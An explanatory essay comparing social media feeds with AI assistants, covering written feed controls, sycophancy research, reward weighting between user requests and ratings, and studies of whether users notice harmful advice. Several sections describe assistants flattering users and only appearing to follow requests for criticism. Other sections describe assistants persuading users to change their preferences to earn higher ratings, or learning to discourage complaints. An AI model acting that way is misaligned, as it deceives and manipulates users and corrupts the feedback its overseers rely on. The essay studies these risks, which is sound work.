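These tools make feeds much more like assistants. Someone can now ask YouTube for calm woodworking videos and get a feed of them. *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?* (Carson, 2026) recommends the feature to Engadget's readers. But the main YouTube feed remains, and The News International reports that whatever people watch in a custom feed also affects their other recommendations. Meta also combines what users write with what it infers from their behaviour. Its announcement does not disclose the weight of each, which mattered so much in the film example.

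Threads' seven-day limit suits a request such as "more about the World Cup" but is too short for most resolutions. A person who wants to see fewer angry political posts has to renew the request every week, including the weeks when he is angriest.

Social Media Today expects hardly anyone to use Instagram's tool and thinks it mainly reassures people that they could use it. Some participants at the 2024 workshop similarly doubted that people would use written controls, since few used even simple buttons. Assistants have a clear advantage because people ordinarily use them by typing requests, so every user says what they want in some form. Low use is a problem only for standing instructions, which people have to think of and write separately.

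### The foresight needed to steer a system that learns from behaviour

A feed user without written controls can still try to train the software by ignoring tempting posts. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how far ahead such a user must look for this to be worthwhile.

The model has two kinds of item, tempting and rewarding. As in the model of moreish content, the user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. People stay longer with tempting items, so an algorithm that maximizes engagement tends to show those. The user can reduce this tendency by not opening them, but then she gets nothing from the items she refuses.

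Suppose a rewarding item is worth 10 to her and a tempting one is worth 8. If she gives in, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses once and the algorithm understands, she gets nothing now and 10 every time after that. She gains 2 per item from then on, but it takes several items to recover the 8 she gave up. If she values each interaction γ times as much as the one before it, refusing is better when

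γ × 10 > 8, or γ > 0.8.

Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of interactions that she takes into account. In general, she needs a horizon longer than

R / (R − T)

where R is the value of a rewarding item and T is the value of a tempting one. Here the answer is 5. A user with a shorter horizon will keep opening tempting items, and the algorithm will keep showing them. The formula applies when most other users prefer the tempting items, so that the algorithm shows them by default. If enough people share her tastes, the algorithm will show her rewarding items without any sacrifice on her part.

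A button that signals disinterest shortens the horizon, even if pressing it costs a little effort. She can then reveal her preferences with the button and still open some of the tempting items. If c is the cost of pressing it and k is the time people spend on a rewarding item divided by the time they spend on a tempting one, the horizon she needs falls to

(R − kT + c) / (R − T).

The table assumes that R is 10, c is 1 and people stay twice as long with tempting items, so k is 0.5.

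| Value of a tempting item | Horizon needed without a button | Horizon needed with a button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.5 |

The burden is heaviest when tempting items are almost as good as rewarding ones, because giving up something decent for a small improvement takes more patience than giving up something worthless.

Even a button that took no effort to press would only reduce the number in the middle row to 3. In the model, the algorithm still maximizes engagement after learning what she prefers, so it will stop showing tempting items only if she opens fewer than half of them. Telling a system what one wants therefore helps much less if the system is optimized for something else. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm is given users' strategies, so the exact numbers don't describe any real platform.

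Shirali applies the model to chatbots too. A therapy chatbot that validates everything a client says may keep him talking longer while delaying his progress. The same reasoning works if the system maximizes ratings instead of time. If a user asks for criticism but rates praise more highly, he will have to start marking down praise he enjoys to get it.

A person's clicks quickly change his own social media feed, but rating the responses of today's assistants has very little effect for him, because his ratings are a tiny part of the data that trains a model for everyone. He can change an assistant's next response by giving it written instructions, as long as it has been trained to follow them, so he doesn't need to plan ahead.

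### Whether asking for criticism works

Pulipaka and colleagues found that current assistants become much less sycophantic when told to put accuracy first. The instruction worked even though the simulated user kept pressing for support, but the researchers wrote it, and each conversation had only five user messages. The results don't show whether a user's own instruction would still work after fifty messages, or after the user had told the assistant to forget it.

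The wording of a request also matters, because an assistant can be sycophantic even when asked for criticism. If a user asks it to be brutal, it may please them by finding serious faults in everything. The table compares three invented assistants, assuming that half of all business plans are seriously flawed.

| Assistant | Criticizes flawed plans | Criticizes sound plans | Chance that a criticized plan is flawed | Chance that a praised plan is flawed |
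|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Brutal on request | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Accurate | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

An assistant told to be harsh criticizes nearly every bad plan, but it criticizes good plans nearly as often, so its criticism is almost no evidence that a plan is bad. Asking for accuracy should help more, so a user would do better to ask whether the plan will work and what evidence would change the answer.

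Judging by their use of feed controls, few people will probably write such an instruction. Those who need it most may be the least likely to write it, since someone who believes the praise has no reason to ask for less. Developers' defaults will therefore affect far more people than an optional setting. An instruction that reduces sycophancy can also make an assistant colder, which gives users a reason to remove it and companies a reason not to make it the default.

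### The request or the rating

An assistant follows instructions because its training rewarded it for doing so. Developers can base this reward on whether a rater or another model judges that the response did what the user asked, or on the user's own reaction afterwards. Meta's hearts and the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added in April 2025 measure the user's reaction. Companies combine several rewards, so their relative weight matters when a user dislikes getting what he requested.

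Suppose a novelist asks for a blunt review of a weak first chapter. The scores out of 10 are invented.

| Response | How well it follows the request | The novelist's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the plot makes no sense | 9 | 5 |
| Sounds blunt but criticizes only the commas | 6 | 8 |
| Praises the chapter | 1 | 7 |

If the request has weight w and the rating has weight 1 − w, the honest review scores 5 + 4w and the review about commas scores 8 − 2w. The honest review scores highest only if w is more than half. Below that, training favours a response with the tone the novelist asked for and little of the substance. Open praise never scores highest, so he would see that his instruction had some effect and might conclude that it had worked.

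A platform faces the same choice when it decides how much weight to give a written request in its ranking. CTRL-Rec learns from a model's judgement of whether an item fits the request, and later clicks can't change that judgement. Both feeds and assistants can understand a written request, and a feed that gave that judgement a high weight could follow its users' stated wishes more faithfully than an assistant whose developer relied on thumbs-up ratings.

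A rating given later can still contain useful information. People sometimes regret their requests, and the novelist may have learned that he works better with encouragement. To tell this apart from hurt pride, a developer could ask him a month later whether the review had improved the book.

### When the assistant influences the wish

Following a person's stated wishes is a good standard only if the assistant has not shaped them for its own purposes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, analysed this problem in an earlier paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Most training methods assume that a person's wants stay the same. Their framework allows wants to change over time, including through the AI's own actions. They show that training which ignores these changes can reward an AI for influencing people's preferences in ways they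 may not truly want.

Suppose a user wants criticism and would rate each critical session 6 out of 10 and each flattering one 2. If the assistant criticizes him for ten sessions, his ratings total 60. It could instead spend the first session flattering him and arguing that beginners need encouragement. If this persuades him, he will ask for praise in the other nine sessions and rate each one 9, for a total of 83. By his original preferences, those same ten sessions would total only 20.

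| Whose preferences count | Criticize throughout | Persuade him to want praise |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences at the time of each session | 60 | 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 |
| His original preferences | 60 | 20 |
| His final preferences | 60 | 90 |

An assistant that persuades a user to change what he wants can then follow every request he makes and earn excellent ratings, even though he would have objected when he wrote his original instruction. Asking him at the end whether he is happy with the assistant wouldn't reveal the problem, because he would sincerely say yes.

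Always using his original preferences would prevent this but would also rule out a lot of good influence. Teachers, for instance, often get pupils to enjoy books they would once have refused to open. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what an AI should do for someone whose preferences can change. Each one either risked encouraging unwanted influence or was too cautious, and they concluded there may be no straightforward solution.

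They also found that a short optimization horizon can partly help. If training scores each session separately, the flattering first session receives 2 instead of 6, because the assistant gets no credit for the higher ratings that follow. This protection disappears if the persuasion is itself pleasant, because a user who enjoys hearing that he deserves more encouragement may rate even the first session highly.

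Feeds can influence preferences too, as Russell argued. Instagram's list of topics is mildly circular in the same way, because people choose among interests that the software inferred from what it had shown them. An assistant can also discuss what a person wants and give reasons to want something else. The persuasion experiments suggest that this could change people's preferences, although they mostly measured political opinions and much of the effect faded within months. They did not test whether assistants change what people want from assistants.

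Memory creates a milder version of the problem. If a user rates a few gentle responses highly, a memory system might store "prefers encouraging feedback" as though the user had written it. Developers could reduce this risk by storing what users wrote separately from what the software inferred, and by letting only the user change a standing instruction.

### How much the advantage is worth

People constantly tell AI assistants what they want, without needing to find a setting, and can correct the assistant if it misunderstands. For a single response, this is a large and reliable benefit. Written feed controls offer some of the same benefit to people who use them, but a feed still starts showing posts before the user has asked for anything.

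An assistant's advantage over a feed is smaller for standing instructions. These can reduce sycophancy considerably, but most people probably won't write them, and training on ratings can weaken their effect in ways that are hard to see. An assistant could be much better than a feed at handling people's wishes about their own wants, since it can understand such a wish and help a person act on it. But approval training is also most likely to work against users in these cases, because they will often enjoy the responses they were trying to avoid.

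More capable assistants will understand vague or conflicting wishes better, which should make them more useful if their rewards depend on fulfilling what users asked for. But if their rewards depend mainly on how users feel afterwards, they will also get better at appearing to comply and at persuading people to ask for something easier.

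## Whether users notice when the system serves them badly

Users can push a company to fix its product only if they notice that it has served them badly. They can then complain, leave, warn their friends or sue. Thousands of lawsuits accuse social media companies of deliberately making their platforms addictive, and one of them, K.G.M. v. Meta, ended in a decision against Meta and Google in March 2026 (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026, *Digital addiction*). Someone whose AI assistant called a weak business plan brilliant may instead blame the economy for his losses, and so see no reason to sue the company that made the assistant.

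### Regret about feeds

Many feed users think they use feeds too much. In 2020 Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. More than half thought they used their phones too much. About 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, while 42% wanted no change.

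Complaining in a survey is easy, so the researchers also tested whether people would act. They gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app, which blocked the app once the limit was reached. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group used it, and the group's time on the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who are happy with their scrolling have no reason to pay to limit it, so this is much better evidence of regret than a survey answer.

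In another part of the experiment, some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so scrolling is partly a habit. From the two results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. These problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

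The time limits removed less than half of those 48 minutes, perhaps partly because people don't see the whole problem. *Digital Addiction* (2021), the original paper on the experiment, found that they were partially unaware of their own lack of self-control, so some of the harm goes unnoticed even with feeds.

Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They note that people can overuse something and still value it highly. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans. The 31% includes web browsing and messages to friends, so ranking algorithms cause only part of it. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits, and the tool would probably have had less effect without that help.

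### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

People who regret using a feed may have good reasons to stay. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments in which real money depended on the answers of college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Economists usually measure a product's value to someone by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. But someone who leaves a platform while everyone else stays can miss the parties that people arrange there.

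An invented example shows why this matters. The table gives the value of one month to a student in three situations.

| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| She and her friends all use the app | $10 |
| Her friends use it and she doesn't | −$40 |
| Nobody uses it | $20 |

A hypothetical student would need at least $50 to quit an app alone for a month, but would pay up to $10 for it to disappear for everyone. The usual method counts only the first figure, so it values the app at $50 a month to her. In a 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues found the same pattern among real college students. The two platforms they studied had a positive value by the usual measure, but a negative one after the researchers counted the cost that users impose on non-users. Large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist. College students may feel more pressure than most people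 to use what their peers use, so the result may not hold for older users.

A feed can therefore have a high return rate even when many of its users know that it makes them worse off. Assistants have much less of this problem, because people who stop using ChatGPT don't lose touch with their friends. Users can easily switch to another assistant, but they first have to realize that theirs gives bad advice.

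### When flattery earns the better rating

A platform that optimizes for clicks can check whether it serves users well by asking them if they are glad they stayed. Their answers may contradict their clicks, as they did for political posts on X. A developer that trains an assistant on approval has already optimized for users' favourable judgment, so asking users to judge the assistant again will usually get a favourable answer, even if its advice was bad.

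The best evidence on this question is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Across 11,587 prompts, including requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

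The forum's verdict isn't always right, and the models are old by now. The team tested them between March and August 2025, according to its 2025 preprint. The more important results come from three experiments with 2,405 Americans, in which Cheng and colleagues compared responses that endorsed a person's conduct with responses that criticized it. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat.

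The table shows how people who got the endorsing responses differed from those who got the critical ones. The points are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, human or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
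| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views about what had happened. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

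People nevertheless preferred the endorsing assistant. In the live chats, they rated its responses 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They also had more trust in its competence and honesty. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but the reply influenced them just as much.

Few participants seem to have suspected flattery. According to the preprint, 7% of those who received endorsing responses and 8% of those who received critical ones described the AI as objective or unbiased in comments they wrote afterwards, a difference that was not significant. This is weak evidence that they thought the two equally objective, because it counts only what people chose to mention. A separate result suggests that the more objective people thought their adviser was, the more an endorsement strengthened their view that they were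 right.

The results are harder to apply to ordinary assistants because the critical version in the live chats was instructed to treat whatever the user had done as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A user who had behaved well would have been right to give it a low rating. The experiments also had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as support. They therefore show how much an adviser's stance can change someone's view of a quarrel, but not how much of the difference between the two versions came from flattery rather than criticism. Participants answered the questions straight after the conversation, so the experiments don't show how many apologized later anyway.

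### How users rated worrying conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between users and Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models classified the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them. The team looked for conversations that risked leading users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually can't show what happened to the user afterwards.

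Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those about software.

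Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations where the risk was moderate or severe.

Ratings were very different in the few conversations with signs of actual harm. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say it had gone badly. A typical complaint was "it wasn't me". These conversations got far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those where users had apparently adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. But where users had apparently come to believe something false, ratings stayed above average. In the cases the researchers describe, people thanked Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy, and some ended relationships because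 of it. Most still believed in the conspiracy when the conversation ended.

Anthropic summarizes this as a gap between how people see such conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. That is a reasonable guess, but the study did not track whether any user's opinion changed over time. It compared ratings of different conversations, each rated as a whole. The low ratings also result partly from how the researchers identified harmful actions. They often relied on users' expressions of regret, such as "you made me do stupid things," and people who write this are unlikely to press thumbs-up.

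The classification can detect regret only if the user reports it in the same conversation. Someone who sends a cruel message on Monday and regrets it on Friday may never open that chat again. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their rates of actual harm (0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions) as probable minimums.

A reward model can favour different responses from the ones users prefer. In one study, researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited worrying responses, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the ones that scored highest with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more responses barely changed how often the chosen one was worrying. Training directly on users' thumbs-up ratings would probably have made worrying responses more common.

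### What a month of chatbot use can show

Some harms build up so slowly that a user could hardly trace them to any one conversation. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such harms in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, using the trial of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

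The first version of the paper reported several differences between the groups, such as slightly less loneliness among people who used voice. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes remains, regardless of group.

The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that doesn't prove heavy use caused the harm. A break-up in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Use was mostly light, averaging just over five minutes a day, with the heaviest user at about 28. A better test would copy Allcott's experiment and pay a random half of regular users to talk to their chatbots less.

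Researchers with more than 300,000 messages and four weeks of questionnaires could not tell whether the chatbot made people lonelier, so a lonely person is unlikely to work it out alone. Slow harms from feeds are also hard to notice, but people who scroll too much can at least see how much time they spend, and most of Allcott's participants wanted to reduce their screen time. Someone who gets poor advice from an assistant for ten minutes a day has no similar warning sign, because the assistant takes up little of their time.

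### Failures that users do notice

Users often notice when an assistant serves them badly. Vocal users rejected the flattering update to GPT-4o within days, which suggests that people can recognize sycophancy. However, other users had preferred the same version in A/B tests, and the person who proposed a soggy cereal cafe could recognize the flattery because he already knew the idea was terrible and didn't need the advice. People may also notice a sudden change more easily than a constant fault, since the earlier version that OpenAI restored was also flattering but stayed in use for months.

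Users notice mistakes more reliably in practical tasks. If a tap keeps dripping, a program crashes, or a recommended train turns out not to run on Sundays, the user learns of the mistake without having to suspect the assistant. About 40% of the Claude conversations in the study were about software, so a large part of what people do with assistants gets a partial test of this kind.

### Tasks with a later check and advice without one

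For a failure to influence training, it has to become visible, the user has to trace it to the assistant, and the developer has to hear about it. Suppose an assistant can give a pleasing but faulty response, which the user rates 9 out of 10, or a sound one, which the user rates 8. If the user later discovers the fault and reports it, the developer replaces the 9 with a 1. When the probability of this is p, the faulty response earns 9 − 8p on average, so the sound one wins only if

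9 − 8p < 8, or p > 12.5%.

The table estimates p for three requests by multiplying the three probabilities. All the figures are invented.

| Request | Failure becomes visible | User traces it to the assistant | User reports it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to fix a leaking tap | 95% | 90% | 20% | 17% |
| Whether a business plan is sound | 70% | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Who was to blame in a quarrel with a sister | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.4% |

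Training favours the sound response only for the tap, and it would stop doing so if 10% of users reported failures instead of 20%. A visible failure is therefore not enough to make training favour the sound response if hardly anyone goes back to change a rating. The business plan fails visibly, but its owner can blame the economy, his partner or the weather. In the quarrel, the main loss is a reconciliation that never happens. The user can't see how his sister would have responded to an apology, so he doesn't notice that anything has gone wrong.

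A developer can raise the last of the three probabilities by contacting users some weeks later. If every user answered, p would rise to 14% for the business plan, just enough for the sound response to win, but it would still be only 2% for the quarrel. So asking later helps most where users know by then that something went wrong but had no reason to report it.

The wording of the question matters too. The ratings of Claude suggest that someone who has adopted a false belief will say the advice was excellent. Questions about events, such as whether the business is still trading or whether the sisters are speaking, would be better because the answers depend less on what the assistant persuaded the user to think. The developer would also have to allow for people who don't reply, since someone who lost his savings may not want to answer a survey.

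Comparing groups can reveal harm that no individual can see. Cheng's participants did not know that a different response would have made them more willing to apologize, and only the comparison between randomly assigned groups showed it. Companies could use their A/B tests to study outcomes in the same way. Suppose that a month after asking about a quarrel, 40% of people with one version are still not speaking to the other person, compared with 30% of those with another version. With about 350 replies per group, a standard test would detect this gap 80% of the time. That is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but it would have to wait a month and ask people about private matters.

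### Whether approval hides harm that clicks would reveal

Clicks alone don't reveal harm either, because a feed's logs count an evening of unwanted scrolling as a success. But a company that ranks by clicks can still use users' opinions as a separate check. A company that trains on those opinions largely loses that check, and so do feed platforms to the extent that they now rank by survey answers.

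When advice is hard to check, users are less likely to notice harm from an assistant trained on their approval than from a feed ranked by clicks. On practical tasks they are no less likely to notice, because they find out that the response failed, whatever they first thought of it.

Users' later behaviour can sometimes reveal mistakes that their ratings of an assistant missed. A user may give a thumbs-up to a repair guide and return the next morning with the same leak, or praise a draft letter and then rewrite every line before sending it. This check works provided the developer keeps records of such behaviour for checking and does not also train the assistant to score better on them. Otherwise the assistant could learn to discourage people from coming back with complaints.

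Better assistants will make fewer mistakes, but users may also become less likely to catch the ones that remain, because people who find an error in only one of every thousand answers stop checking sooner than people who find one in every ten. Developers will also get a less complete picture from complaints. The share of rated Claude conversations with worrying features rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but one possible explanation they give is that more capable models gave people fewer obvious failures to complain about, so harder-to-see problems made up more of the feedback.
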